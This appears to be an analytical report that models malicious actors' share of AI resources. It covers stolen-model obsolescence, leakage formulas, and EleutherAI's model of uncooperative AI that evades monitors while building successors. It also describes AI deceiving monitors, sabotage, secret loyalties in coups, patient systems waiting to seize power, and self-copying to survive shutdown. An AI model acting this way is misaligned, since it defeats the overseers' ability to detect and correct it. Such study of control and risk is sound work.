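Every AI system, including the copies that malicious groups have downloaded, soon loses its competitive value because better systems appear. This *obsolescence* weakens any malicious group that can't replace its AI, but it also uses up the safe majority's lead, which the majority has to regain with each generation of models.

### One theft or a steady supply

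Suppose a malicious group steals the best AI in the world on the day its developer finishes it, and never gets another model. If the frontier doubles in capability every year, the stolen model is half as capable as the frontier after one year and an eighth as capable after three. A second group steals nothing and instead downloads every new open-weight model. These models are about four months behind the frontier, so this group stays at about 79% of the frontier's capability. The stolen model is better than the open-weight models for only about four months.

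A malicious minority that would otherwise hold 1% would effectively hold 0.13% if all of it used three-year-old copies. With current open models, it effectively holds 0.80%. It doesn't have to update often, since a group that downloads the latest open model once a year averages 57% of the frontier's level, and one that does so every two years averages 43%.

Real models show a similar pattern. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model Alibaba released in July 2025, scores 145. GPT-5, released two weeks later, scores 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161. A group that kept using the Qwen model went from 5 points behind to 16, while a group that switched to GLM-5.2 in June 2026 was about 9 points behind. If each point adds 9% to research effort, the group that kept Qwen fell from 65% of the leader's level to 24%, and the group that switched was at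 48%. If each point adds 4%, the first group fell from 82% to 53%, and the second was at 71%.

The renewing group fell somewhat further behind too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025, though the scores are uncertain by several points.

A frozen model can still do everything it could do when the group stole it, but the price of that work falls as newer AI does it better or more cheaply. Suppose the group's growth rate falls in proportion to its AI's level relative to the frontier, from 18% a year at first to 9% after one year and 4.5% after two. Its resources then grow by only about 30% in total over all future years. If the safe side keeps growing at 20%, the group's odds fall tenfold in about 13 years, compared with 115 in the running example.

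Obsolescence slows the malicious minority's growth only if the minority can't get newer models or invest in companies that have them. The safe majority provides most of this access by publishing models, renting them out and accepting investors' money. If developers stopped publishing models near the frontier, anyone who relied on downloads could keep using the older models but would get no better ones.

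### How long models stay in front

GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, according to the article, and later models have overtaken each other in smaller steps.

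*The AI Colander*, an investor's blog post (Tunguz, 2026), gives a similar average of 41 days. Large improvements are less frequent. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, Tunguz found a median of about three and a half months between gains of at least 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined test score. His data start in November 2025.

Customers also move on quickly. Tunguz reports that a model keeps between just under 10% and about 40% of its users in the fifth month. Some leave for a better model and others for a cheaper one. For example, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on a coding test while processing 60% less text.

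These figures describe competition within the safe majority, since nearly all the companies and customers belong to it. The majority's lead over people who rely on open models can stay at four months no matter how often the leading company changes. The turnover is a bigger problem for any plan that relies on one careful company staying ahead. The user figures also don't measure how long a model remains usable, since someone with a private copy can keep running it as long as they have suitable hardware.

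### Leads that expire and leads that last

A four-month AI lead lets the safe side do about 26% more work per unit of resources than the malicious side. The models behind that lead soon become obsolete, so the lead's effect over decades depends on what the safe side acquires while it is ahead.

Suppose a generation of AI lasts a year, and in every generation one side's AI is 10% better than the other's. At one extreme, a coin toss decides which side is ahead, and the benefits of the lead disappear when the generation ends. The malicious share is then either 0.91% or 1.10% each year and averages about 1%. At the other extreme, the safe side is ahead every time and turns its whole advantage into lasting resources, so its size relative to the malicious side grows by 10% every generation.

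The table also includes a mixed case, in which a coin toss decides who is ahead but the winner keeps what it gains. Its ranges cover one standard deviation on either side.

| Generations | Coin toss, nothing kept | Coin toss, gains kept | Safe side always ahead, gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% or 1.10% | 0.91% or 1.10% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 0.91% or 1.10% | 0.74% to 1.35% | 0.39% |
| 25 | 0.91% or 1.10% | 0.62% to 1.60% | 0.09% |

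The malicious share falls steadily only if the safe side keeps its AI lead and the gains from that lead last. The safe side has kept its lead in the sense that the best closed models have stayed ahead of the best open ones. It is harder to know how much of the gains last. If none do, the malicious share stays at 0.80%. To produce the 2-point growth gap of the running example, the safe side would have to turn roughly a twelfth of its 26% advantage into lasting resources every year.

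Money, power stations and customer data can outlast the AI model that helped acquire them. For example, a firm whose trading model is the best for only seven weeks still keeps the profits. Institutions can also outlast a model, such as a bank's system for spotting suspicious payments. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of their research with Nicholas Brown, Heim and Pilz argue that a leader might keep its position after losing its technical advantage. Its size may lower its costs, or its product may be more useful because many other people use it. They add that a small advantage can bring very large rewards where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law.

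Chips hold their value less well than money. According to Heim and Pilz, the computing power a dollar buys in AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, a chip bought four years ago provides a quarter of the computing power the same money buys today. The record of leading models also suggests that a technical lead in one generation of AI gives only a weak advantage in the next. OpenAI led for a year with GPT-4, but the lead later changed hands more than once, although that year may have brought OpenAI customers and investment that test scores don't measure.

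The malicious side can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Suppose the whole malicious minority uses a stolen model to double its resources before the model becomes obsolete. Its share rises from 1% to 2%. At the running example's growth gap, that share takes 35 years to return to 1%, long after the model has lost its value.

### Obsolete in competition, still able to do harm

A model that nobody would pay for can still be dangerous. *Relative capability* is the capability of an actor's AI divided by that of the frontier AI on the same day. A *fixed harm threshold* is the capability at which AI can help a group cause a particular harm, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen, assuming defences stay the same. When other AI improves, a model that no longer changes loses relative capability, but if it was already above the threshold, it stays above it unless someone uses the newer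 AI to improve defences.

Suppose the frontier's capability is 1 today and doubles every year, and some harm has a threshold of 4. The frontier reaches the threshold in two years, and open models reach it four months later. The table compares a group that keeps updating its model with one that downloads the open model that day and never updates it.

| Years after the download | Frozen copy, relative to frontier | Frozen copy, relative to threshold | Renewed copy, relative to frontier | Renewed copy, relative to threshold |
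|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 79% | 200% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 79% | 800% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 100% | 79% | 3,200% |

After five years the frozen copy is almost useless for competing with other businesses, but it can help with the harm as well as it did on the first day. If developers had stopped publishing a month before open models reached the threshold, the group would have had a model at 94% of the threshold. Cutting off new models slows a malicious group's growth at any point, but it prevents this kind of harm only if it happens before open models cross the threshold.

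This is why it matters that nobody can withdraw open weights. Heim and Pilz describe the spread of capabilities through published parameters as irreversible. A hosting site can delete a model, but anyone who already has the file can still share it. This irreversibility hardly matters for economic competition, because the old copies lose their value anyway.

A frozen model may even become more dangerous as hardware gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget pays for almost three times as many copies after three years and nearly six times as many after five. The safe side can buy the same chips, so the malicious group gains no relative advantage. But if a harm depends on having enough copies or attempts, the group gets closer to being able to cause it.

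Groups that haven't downloaded a model could eventually train their own as training gets cheaper, and some dangerous models might be cheap to train from the start. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. Such models could help someone develop a biological weapon and still take little computing power to train.

Heim and Pilz illustrate the difference between the two measures with a larger and a smaller developer. By the time the smaller developer's AI has dangerous capability X, the larger developer's AI has an even more dangerous capability, Y. The larger developer is still as far ahead, but more people now have X.

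An old model stops being able to help with a harm only when defences raise the level of capability needed to cause it. If defences raise that threshold by 20% a year, a model with twice the required capability falls below it after about four years. Software companies can fix the flaws an old hacking model exploits, at least on machines whose owners install the updates. Protecting people from a new pathogen is harder, because they need physical things such as vaccines and clean air.

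### Do aims survive a change of generation?

So far, this report has assumed that each side keeps the same aims as its technology changes. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) considered whether those aims would last. He started with a deliberately naive model, in which whoever controls the world's resources today also controls whatever those resources produce. In this model, a group that had 1% of resources and reinvested everything could still have 1% centuries later.

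History hasn't worked like this. Christiano thought this was mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can fully control them from one generation to the next. Children don't reliably share their parents' values, governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, and when owners die, the managers who take over want slightly different things. In addition, most of the world's income goes to wages, so someone who owns 1% of its capital receives only about 0.3% of its income.

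Wages alone can have as large an effect as the growth gap in the running example. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income and the world's capital grows at 3% a year. A person with 1% of the capital and no wages supplies only 0.3% of the new capital, so their share shrinks by 2.1% a year. This is slightly faster than the malicious side's odds fall with a 2-point gap.

Christiano expected advanced AI to reverse these effects. If machines do all the work, a person who owns 1% of the capital also owns about 1% of the machines and receives 1% of the income. The owner can "probably, eventually" choose the machines' values, and a machine can keep managing the fortune for the same aims after the owner dies. Redistribution might also weaken if machines that share their owners' values gain political representation. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the division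 of resources soon after human-level AI arrives would last for a very long time.

This makes the growth formula more realistic, because the formula assumes that each side keeps its resources and aims. It also removes some reasons to expect malicious groups to fade away on their own. A human group that plans to carry out a massacre in fifty years has to find new members who still want to do it, while an AI manager could keep the same plan all that time without having to persuade anyone.

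Owners may find it much harder to preserve good aims than the naive model assumes. Christiano worried that the arrival of advanced AI could itself shift much of the world's influence to machines with values alien to people, even without a sudden catastrophe.

### Proving safety again

Developers can't yet reliably choose an AI system's aims. A safe model doesn't guarantee a safe successor, because the successor is trained differently and can do things that nobody could test in the older model. EleutherAI expect each generation of AI systems to be less cooperative than the last if the people and systems building them neglect the problem, because resisting oversight often helps an AI achieve other goals. They also predicted that newer tests would reveal more misbehaviour in the same model, and found support for this in Anthropic's published model reports. A good safety result can therefore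 become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

The effect of failures depends on whether developers correct them. Suppose 1% of safe systems become unsafe in each generation. If developers find and repair all of them before building the next generation, 1% of systems are unsafe at any time. If every failure carries over instead, 22% are unsafe after 25 generations, or about seven years with a new generation every three and a half months. Most of these unsafe systems wouldn't be trying to cause mass death or seize power, so the malicious share would be smaller than 22%.

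Each generation also needs its own tests, which slow growth more when generations are short. Adding a month of testing to each one-year generation lowers the safe side's growth rate from 20% to 18.5%, but adding a month to each three-and-a-half-month generation lowers it to 15.6%. That is below the malicious side's 18%, so the malicious share rises. Testing slows growth less if developers can do it while they are still training the model, or if AI does much of the work.

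### Does it matter whether today's AI is safe?

The alignment of today's AI, meaning how well its aims match what people want, might seem fairly unimportant because today's systems may be too weak to take over the world and companies will retire them within a few years. EleutherAI assume that each major release replaces half of the training process that shapes a model's behaviour. On that assumption, only about 3% of today's process will be left after five releases.

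Today's AI systems help build their successors by writing code, preparing training data and checking experiments. A system with harmful aims that is too weak to seize power could still misreport a few safety results or influence the training of a stronger system, which might then pass those aims to its own successor. The aims could survive long after the developer retires the original system.

This process could also spread good behaviour. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a chain in which trustworthy AI systems build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which then does the same, so no system has to align one that is vastly more intelligent than itself. AI might also invent better tools for understanding how another AI works, and might find this easier than humans do if AI systems "think" in a similar way.

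The two views differ mainly over how much of a system's safety carries over. Suppose that an improvement in today's AI is worth one unit of safety, and that a fraction h of it survives each change of generation. Its total value over all generations is:

1 + h + h² + h³ + … = 1 / (1 − h)

If half of an improvement's benefit carries over to each new generation of AI, the total benefit is twice that of the first generation, and most of it comes in the first two generations. If 95% carries over, the total is 20 times the first generation's benefit, and most of it comes later. The same formula gives the total harm from a flaw. The fraction that carries over will probably rise as AI does more of the research, but independent human checks can lower it for flaws without lowering it for improvements.

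A chain of small steps can still fail. A successor that is only slightly more capable may produce work that neither people nor the older AI can check, and an error at that point could pass to every later generation. Developers might also discover that a system has harmful aims without knowing how to remove them. But they don't need to succeed on the first attempt as long as they notice failures and can still correct them.

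Older systems may also remain useful after stronger ones appear, as Greenblatt argued in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025). For instance, a developer that has studied a weaker model for years might trust it to look for suspicious behaviour in a newer one.

The reply is convincing for AI systems that do AI research, but much less so for systems that don't influence later models. A flaw in a customer-service model may well disappear when the company replaces it, but a system with harmful aims that helps to train its successor can pass those aims to a model at the frontier. It then has the continued access that a human thief lacks, and it avoids the four-month lag.

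## How new malicious actors keep appearing

The odds formula accounts for growth in each side's resources but not for movement between the sides. A scientist can become a terrorist, a minister can start planning a coup, and a company can train an AI system that turns out to seek power. *Leakage* is the flow of resources or AI systems from the safe side to the malicious side, by accident, theft, misuse or a change of aims.

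Even a tiny fraction of the safe side's 99 units leaking to the malicious side can outweigh the safe side's faster growth, because the difference in growth rates applies only to the malicious side's 1 unit.

### Adding leakage to the formula

Let a fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the safe side's resources turn malicious each year. Safe resources S otherwise grow at rate g and malicious resources M at rate m, so the two sides change as follows:

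dS/dt = g × S − λ × S

dM/dt = m × M + λ × S

Combining the two lines gives the change in the malicious share s:

ds/dt = λ × (1 − s) − (growth gap) × s × (1 − s)

The term with λ is the leak, and the rest is the equation for closed groups. The share stops changing when the leak adds exactly as much as the growth gap takes away, which happens at:

long-run malicious share = λ / growth gap

The malicious share rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above it. If λ exceeds the growth gap, the leak adds more to the share than the gap removes at every level, so the malicious side ends up with nearly everything.

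Suppose that 0.1% of safe resources turn malicious each year in the running example. In the first year, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the malicious share, while the growth gap removes about 0.02. The malicious share therefore rises, even though a unit of safe resources always earns more than a unit of malicious resources. It grows from 1% to 1.7% after ten years, 3% after 35 and 4.6% after 115, and eventually settles at 5%. The closed formula gives a share of only 0.1% after 115 years.

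| Leakage per year | Long-run malicious share with a gap of 2 points | With a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 100% | 20% |

If the safe majority grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the malicious minority, it is enough for one part in 5,000 of the majority to turn malicious each year to keep the malicious share at 1% forever.

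The malicious actors' starting share doesn't appear in the long-run formula. Even if the police found every malicious actor tomorrow and took everything they owned, a leak of 0.1% a year would bring the malicious share back to 1% in about 11 years.

Faster growth helps only if the leak doesn't speed up with it. When the safe side doubles every nine months and keeps a relative growth gap of one tenth, the gap is about 9 percentage points a year, so a leak of 0.1% a year leads to a malicious share of 1.1%. This might describe people who turn to terrorism, since economic growth probably doesn't make them do so more often. But if developers make mistakes in every new generation of AI, and generations get shorter as growth speeds up, the leak grows along with the gap and the share still goes to 5%.

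### The same balance in genetics

Harmful mutations persist in a population even though their carriers have fewer descendants, because new copies keep arising. In the simplest case, the frequency of a harmful variant settles near the mutation rate divided by the carriers' reproductive disadvantage, which has the same form as the leakage formula.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes a case with two genetic types. One reproduces faster but mutates into the other, which never mutates back. Both types persist as long as the faster one produces more unmutated offspring per parent than the slower one. Once mutation is frequent enough to reverse this, the faster type disappears. In one example, the faster type leaves 3 offspring and the slower type 2, and the faster type mutates twice as often. The faster type disappears when half of its offspring are mutants.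 At that point, a quarter of the slower type's offspring are mutants that die, so each type leaves 1.5 unmutated offspring.

Bull and colleagues stress that a population can lose its faster type without going extinct, and can even keep growing. Similarly, with a leak of 3% a year in the running example, safe resources still grow at 17% a year, but the safe share shrinks towards zero.

They also show that the strict threshold disappears if some mutations reverse, although a very small return flow changes little in practice. Suppose the leak is 3% a year, above the 2-point gap, but 1% of malicious resources return to safe use each year. The malicious share then settles at 63% instead of 100%. If the authorities destroyed that 1% instead, the malicious share would still tend to 100%.

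### AI systems that build AI systems

The formula treats the leak and the gap as fixed. In EleutherAI's model, AI systems can affect both by helping people find misbehaviour or by hiding it. The model covers only AI systems that help build other AI systems. It doesn't include human criminals, so its results aren't forecasts of the malicious share.

In the model, cooperative AI, uncooperative AI and people all contribute labour to producing new AI. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so people matter less and less. The model measures time by the growth of total AI labour. It assumes that anything that speeds up AI development speeds up cooperative and uncooperative AI in the same proportion. Dividing the speed at which the uncooperative share changes by the speed at which total AI labour grows cancels this common factor, so the equations don't depend on calendar time.

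Each time AI labour grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, the uncooperative share changes at this rate:

turnover × (uncooperative fraction of new work − uncooperative share)

*Turnover* measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. EleutherAI set it at 1.75, based on how often companies release major models. Turnover affects how soon the share reaches its long-run level, but not the level itself.

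New uncooperative work comes from leakage and from uncooperative systems that pass on their own habits. Repairs stop part of it:

new uncooperative work = (1 − repaired fraction) × (leakage from people + leakage from cooperative AI + reproduction)

In the central estimates, today's AI labour is 1 unit, of which 0.05 is uncooperative, and human labour is 5 units. People and cooperative AI leak 6.2% of their work, or 0.37 units, and uncooperative AI reproduces its 0.05 units. Repairs stop 28% of these 0.42 units, leaving 0.30 out of about 5.9 units of new work, or 5.1%. This is close to today's 5%, so the uncooperative share barely moves at first.

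Leakage accounts for almost nine tenths of the uncooperative work in this calculation. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's introduction for general readers, likewise describes today's uncooperative behaviour as almost all leakage. Reproduction becomes a larger source as the human contribution shrinks. EleutherAI assume that the two pools reproduce equally well, partly because new training methods inherit so much from old ones, and partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption. Neither pool then outgrows the other through reproduction alone, so repair has to hold the uncooperative pool back.

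### Monitoring against evasion

How much developers can repair depends on how much they notice. EleutherAI compare a stock of documented misbehaviour, which people and cooperative AI add to, with a stock of *evasion*, meaning all the ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice:

observed fraction = documented / (documented + evasion)

Evasion grows even if no AI system is trying to hide anything, because an automated research organisation is much harder to check than an assistant that does a few well-defined jobs. Uncooperative AI adds to this by working out how to avoid the monitors. In the model, each unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

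Developers also need time to fix what they find. At the start, they notice half of the misbehaviour and have fixed about 56% of that half, which gives the 28% above.

Repairs differ in how much work they destroy. A filter that blocks a bad answer destroys whatever effort went into it, while retraining ideally produces a system that does the same job properly. EleutherAI assumes that repair destroys 70% of the work it catches, but its results changed only slightly when it tried every value from zero to 100%.

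If repair kept catching 28% of uncooperative work, the uncooperative share in the equations would be about 16% once human labour became negligible. With evasion included, the share settles at about 25% and repair catches only about 19% of uncooperative work, because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion and leaves fewer cooperative systems to do the monitoring.

### How to stay under 10%

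EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. It then asks how far each estimate would have to change, with the others held fixed, to keep the long-run share below 10%.

| What changes | How far it must change to keep the share under 10% |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | Falls by about half |
| Reproduction of uncooperative AI | Becomes about 30% less effective |
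| Monitoring | Becomes about 3 times more effective |
| Speed of repair | Becomes about 6 times faster |

Faster repair soon reaches a limit. Even if developers fixed every documented problem almost at once, about 8% of AI labour would still be uncooperative, because developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed. Starting with fewer uncooperative systems or making human developers more careful doesn't lower the long-run share. As in the simple formula, that share depends on flows that continue, and the contribution from human developers eventually becomes negligible.

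EleutherAI's rough conclusion from these results is that investment in safety should be about three times larger. This advice depends on the central estimates, which are very uncertain. When EleutherAI drew the main inputs at random from plausible ranges, 35% of the simulated futures stayed under the 10% line. Among those that ended above 20%, the median future crossed that level about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour, and the fastest quarter crossed it within five months.

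Misbehaviour that developers can see gives some warning. If the observed rate when AI labour equals human labour is no higher than today's, the chance of staying under 10% rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But for every good future in the simulations, there is a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely, so a clean record can't prove that AI development is on a safe path.

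A sudden failure would be easier to see than a slow one. Newly uncooperative systems need time to work out how to hide, so their misbehaviour shows up before the monitoring gets worse. EleutherAI compare a sudden failure to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which one generation of AI turns against its developers quite abruptly, and represent it as leakage of 90%. At that rate, keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% requires a 30-fold improvement in both monitoring and repair.

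### Where the estimates come from

AI systems gathered most of the evidence behind the estimates, and people made the final judgements. The observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% combines two different measurements. OpenAI's monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers, found deception in about 4.8% of traffic for o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2 to 3% of simulated coding and research jobs, but in only a fraction of a percent when it made the scenarios more natural.

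EleutherAI point out that these figures could be too high or too low. DeepMind's tests deliberately included reasons to misbehave, which probably raised the rate. But models cheat more on difficult problems, and AI research is harder than most of what OpenAI's customers ask for.

The assumption that monitors notice half of all misbehaviour has weaker support. In experiments, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of AI agents' hidden side tasks, depending on what the monitors were allowed to see. For comparison, organisations have discovered about 43% of computer break-ins themselves, a share that has changed little over a decade.

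Nobody measured leakage directly. EleutherAI assumed that today's 5% uncooperative share is stable, with new uncooperative work exactly replacing what repair and growth remove, and calculated the leakage rate that would keep it there. They also assumed that cooperative AI leaks at the same rate as people. If the present share is still rising, or if AI develops more carefully than people do, the estimate is wrong. The long-run share is more sensitive to leakage than to almost anything else.

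The repair rate is based on real trends. In five of Anthropic's reports on its recent models, misbehaviour scores on a fixed test halved about every four months across successive models. AI labour doubles about every five months on the central estimate, so developers halve a known problem slightly faster than AI labour doubles.

EleutherAI gave evasion an advantage over monitoring because an AI system caught hiding something loses much more than a monitor that misses one case. Developers may retrain the system or shut it down, so it has good reason to put a lot of effort into hiding. EleutherAI chose a factor of 2 but has no strong reason to prefer it to 10.

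### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is to treat all misbehaviour as if it could spread to later AI systems, though hardly any can today. EleutherAI expect this to change and built that into the starting figures, which they admit is crude. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

The model also treats leakage as constant, but in reality it might rise. An AI system that has to build a product with good test scores has little reason to break other rules, but one that has to increase a company's market share may find that honesty and caution make its task harder.

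Other omissions affect the model's results when the uncooperative share is large. Developers in the model never respond to bad news by moving money from new AI to safety, and uncooperative systems never attack cooperative ones. EleutherAI therefore trusts the model less once the share passes 10%, which includes the central result of 25%. The model also leaves out AI-assisted crime and cyberwarfare directed by people.

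An appendix covers uneven reproduction within the uncooperative pool. Suppose half of the pool reproduces at 80% of the normal rate and half at 120%, so the average starts out normal. After five generations, ignoring leakage, the faster half makes up 88% of the pool and the average rate has risen to 115% of normal. That 15% advantage is well above the 3 to 4% that leads to full takeover in the central case. EleutherAI suggests using five pools of each kind instead of one, but each additional pool requires estimates that nobody has.

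They also simulated reproduction and leakage rates that vary over time, for instance because uncooperative systems find a way to spread and developers later block it. This variation lowers the proportion of futures that stay under 10%, because a temporary run of bad luck can have irreversible effects and a good run adds little lasting safety. The proportion falls from 35% to between 25% and 29% with moderate variation, and to between 20% and 27% with strong variation.

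Readers have questioned how well anyone could measure the quantities in the model. EleutherAI propose retesting old AI systems with newer tests, which should eventually reveal nearly all of their misbehaviour. The method assumes that newer tests don't raise more false alarms, but they might, which would inflate the amount of misbehaviour found. One remedy would be to use the newest test to recheck the cases that older tests flagged, and to count the mistakes separately.

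A patient AI system is a bigger problem because it might do honest work in 999 tasks out of 1,000 while waiting for a valuable chance to gain power. Its purpose makes the whole system part of the malicious minority, but a count of uncooperative tasks would barely reflect it. An ideal audit would classify the waiting as uncooperative, but auditors would then have to detect a purpose that hasn't yet led to any visible act.

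### How resources change sides

The wider malicious share also depends on thieves, customers, employees and governments. Recent incidents show how resources or access can reach the wrong people, although several aren't leakage in the strict sense.

The simplest way for new malicious actors to get AI is to steal access to it. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), attackers search for AI models left open to the internet and use them to plan and carry out break-ins. The owner pays for the computing, and the attackers avoid the account bans that an AI provider would impose. The security company Symantec set up a decoy model to study this and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. The attackers described in the article wanted to make money from cryptocurrency, so their purpose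 makes them ordinary criminals within the safe majority, but terrorists could use the same method.

Hijacking a model takes computing power away from its owner, but stealing its weights makes a copy, so the owner loses only exclusivity. Copying therefore leads to a smaller malicious share in the long run. In the running example, if thieves copy resources worth 0.1% of the safe side's total each year instead of taking them, the malicious share settles at 4.8% instead of 5%. The difference is bigger for large leaks: at 2% a year, the share settles at 50% with copying and 100% with taking.

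Misuse of a paid service is harder to classify. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A malicious group that pays full price for such help exchanges money for AI labour, so its share of resources stays the same, although it can do different things with them. Its share rises only if it gets more than it pays for, such as through free accounts or stolen credentials.

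AI systems can also exceed their authority without anybody stealing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better score on a test is dangerous, but it isn't trying to kill people or take over a country. EleutherAI note that uncooperative models can't yet survive without human help, and they think the most important thing to find out is what happens when they can.

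The largest possible leaks come from people who already control a lot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an organisation's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities a coup needs.

Loyal AI workers would remove an important safeguard, which is that human staff might refuse to help a malicious leader. Suppose a coup needs ten senior officials and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to take part. The chance that all ten agree is about one in a thousand. If AI can do the work of nine of them and obeys whoever is in charge, the chance rises to one in two. A single leader who turns malicious can then bring a whole ministry or company with them.

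None of these incidents gives a yearly leakage rate. Journalists and companies report individual cases, but the formula needs the fraction of all safe resources that turned malicious. A rate of 0.1% a year could mean that many small owners turn malicious each year, or that a government with 10% of the world's resources does so once a century. In the second case, the malicious share would jump from 1% to 11% in one year. With a growth gap of 2 points and no further leaks, the share would take 125 years to fall back to 1%, and on average another government would turn malicious before then.

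### Taking resources back

Arrests, seizures, shutdowns and retraining work against the leak. If they remove an extra fraction r of malicious resources each year, the long-run formula becomes:

long-run malicious share = λ / (growth gap + r)

If the leak is 0.1% and the gap is 2 points, r must be 8% a year to keep the malicious share at 1%. This is in addition to any seizures already counted in the growth gap.

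Removal works only on people and systems that someone has identified. If half of the leak goes to people nobody suspects, removing everyone else the moment they turn malicious still leaves a long-run malicious share of 2.5%. Faster repair has the same limitation in EleutherAI's model.

Retraining is the fastest method where it works. At the rate in Anthropic's reports, it leaves only an eighth of a known kind of misbehaviour after a year, and the retrained AI system goes back to useful work. But a developer can retrain only the models it controls, not stolen or downloaded copies.

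Account bans are also quick. Anthropic banned the accounts it had caught misusing Claude, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. A banned group loses access to one service but keeps its money and aims. It can move to an open-weight model or to one that somebody else has left exposed. Arrests can stop a group for longer, but if the police don't also find its money, the remaining members can spend it on the same plan.

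Shutting down an AI system that has copied itself is also difficult because a few surviving copies can multiply again. If investigators find and delete 990 of 1,000 copies, the remaining ten need fewer than seven doublings to replace them. At one doubling a month, that takes less than seven months, provided the system can find enough computers. Seizing the computers as well as deleting the copies would make recovery harder.

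All these methods also affect innocent people by mistake. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack on its servers, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attempted attack. EleutherAI's model has no such mistakes because it never applies repairs to cooperative work.

Mistakes of this kind make up a larger share of all flags as the malicious share falls. Suppose all actors have equal resources, and a screening system catches 90% of malicious actors and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 1% of actors are malicious, slightly more than half of those flagged are innocent. If 0.1% are malicious, 92% of those flagged are innocent. Investigators then spend most of their time on innocent people, and blocking everyone flagged would take about 1% of the safe side's resources and less than a tenth of that amount from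 the malicious side.

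## Whether the minority can do decisive harm first

A small malicious minority doesn't have to outgrow the safe majority if it can already kill a large part of the population or take over a country. Whether the majority's growth protects people from such an attack depends on how the danger changes as both sides get richer. Two simple models that start from the same risk produce very different outcomes.

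### Two models of the same minority

In both models, the risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% a year, and the two sides grow as in the running example, at 20% and 18%. Adding up the yearly risk over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is about 5% when H is 0.05 and about 50% when H is 0.69.

Suppose that the risk follows the malicious share, so that halving the share halves the risk. The share falls by about 2% a year, and so does the risk. A quantity that shrinks at 2% a year adds up, over all future time, to its starting value divided by 0.02:

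H = 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05

The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is therefore about 5%.

Now suppose that the risk follows the malicious side's absolute resources, which grow at 18% a year. After t years the cumulative hazard is:

H = 0.001 × (e^(0.18t) − 1) / 0.18

This reaches 0.69 after about 27 years. By then the yearly risk has risen about 125-fold, although the malicious share has fallen from 1% to 0.6%.

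| Years | Malicious share | Chance of catastrophe so far, if risk follows the share | Chance so far, if risk follows absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 27 | 0.59% | 2.1% | 51% |
| 35 | 0.50% | 2.5% | 95% |
| All future time | Tends to 0% | 4.9% | 100% |

The two models make opposite assumptions about whether the safe side's wealth protects people. If risk depends on the malicious minority's share of total wealth, it does, and doubling both attack and defence leaves the danger unchanged. If risk depends on the minority's absolute wealth, a terrorist with a million dollars is as dangerous in a rich world as in a poor one.

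The truth probably lies in between. Suppose the risk is proportional to malicious resources divided by a power θ (the Greek letter theta) of safe resources. The yearly risk then changes at this rate:

malicious growth rate − θ × safe growth rate

If θ is 1, doubling the safe side's resources halves the danger from a given malicious group, and the annual risk of a catastrophe falls by 2% a year. If θ is 0.9, the annual risk stays at 0.1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling safe resources reduces the danger by only 29%, the annual risk grows by 8% a year, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened passes one half after 50 years. Because the safe side grows only slightly faster than the malicious side, the chance of an eventual catastrophe stays below certainty only if θ is above 0.9, which means that each doubling of safe resources has to remove more than 46% of the danger.

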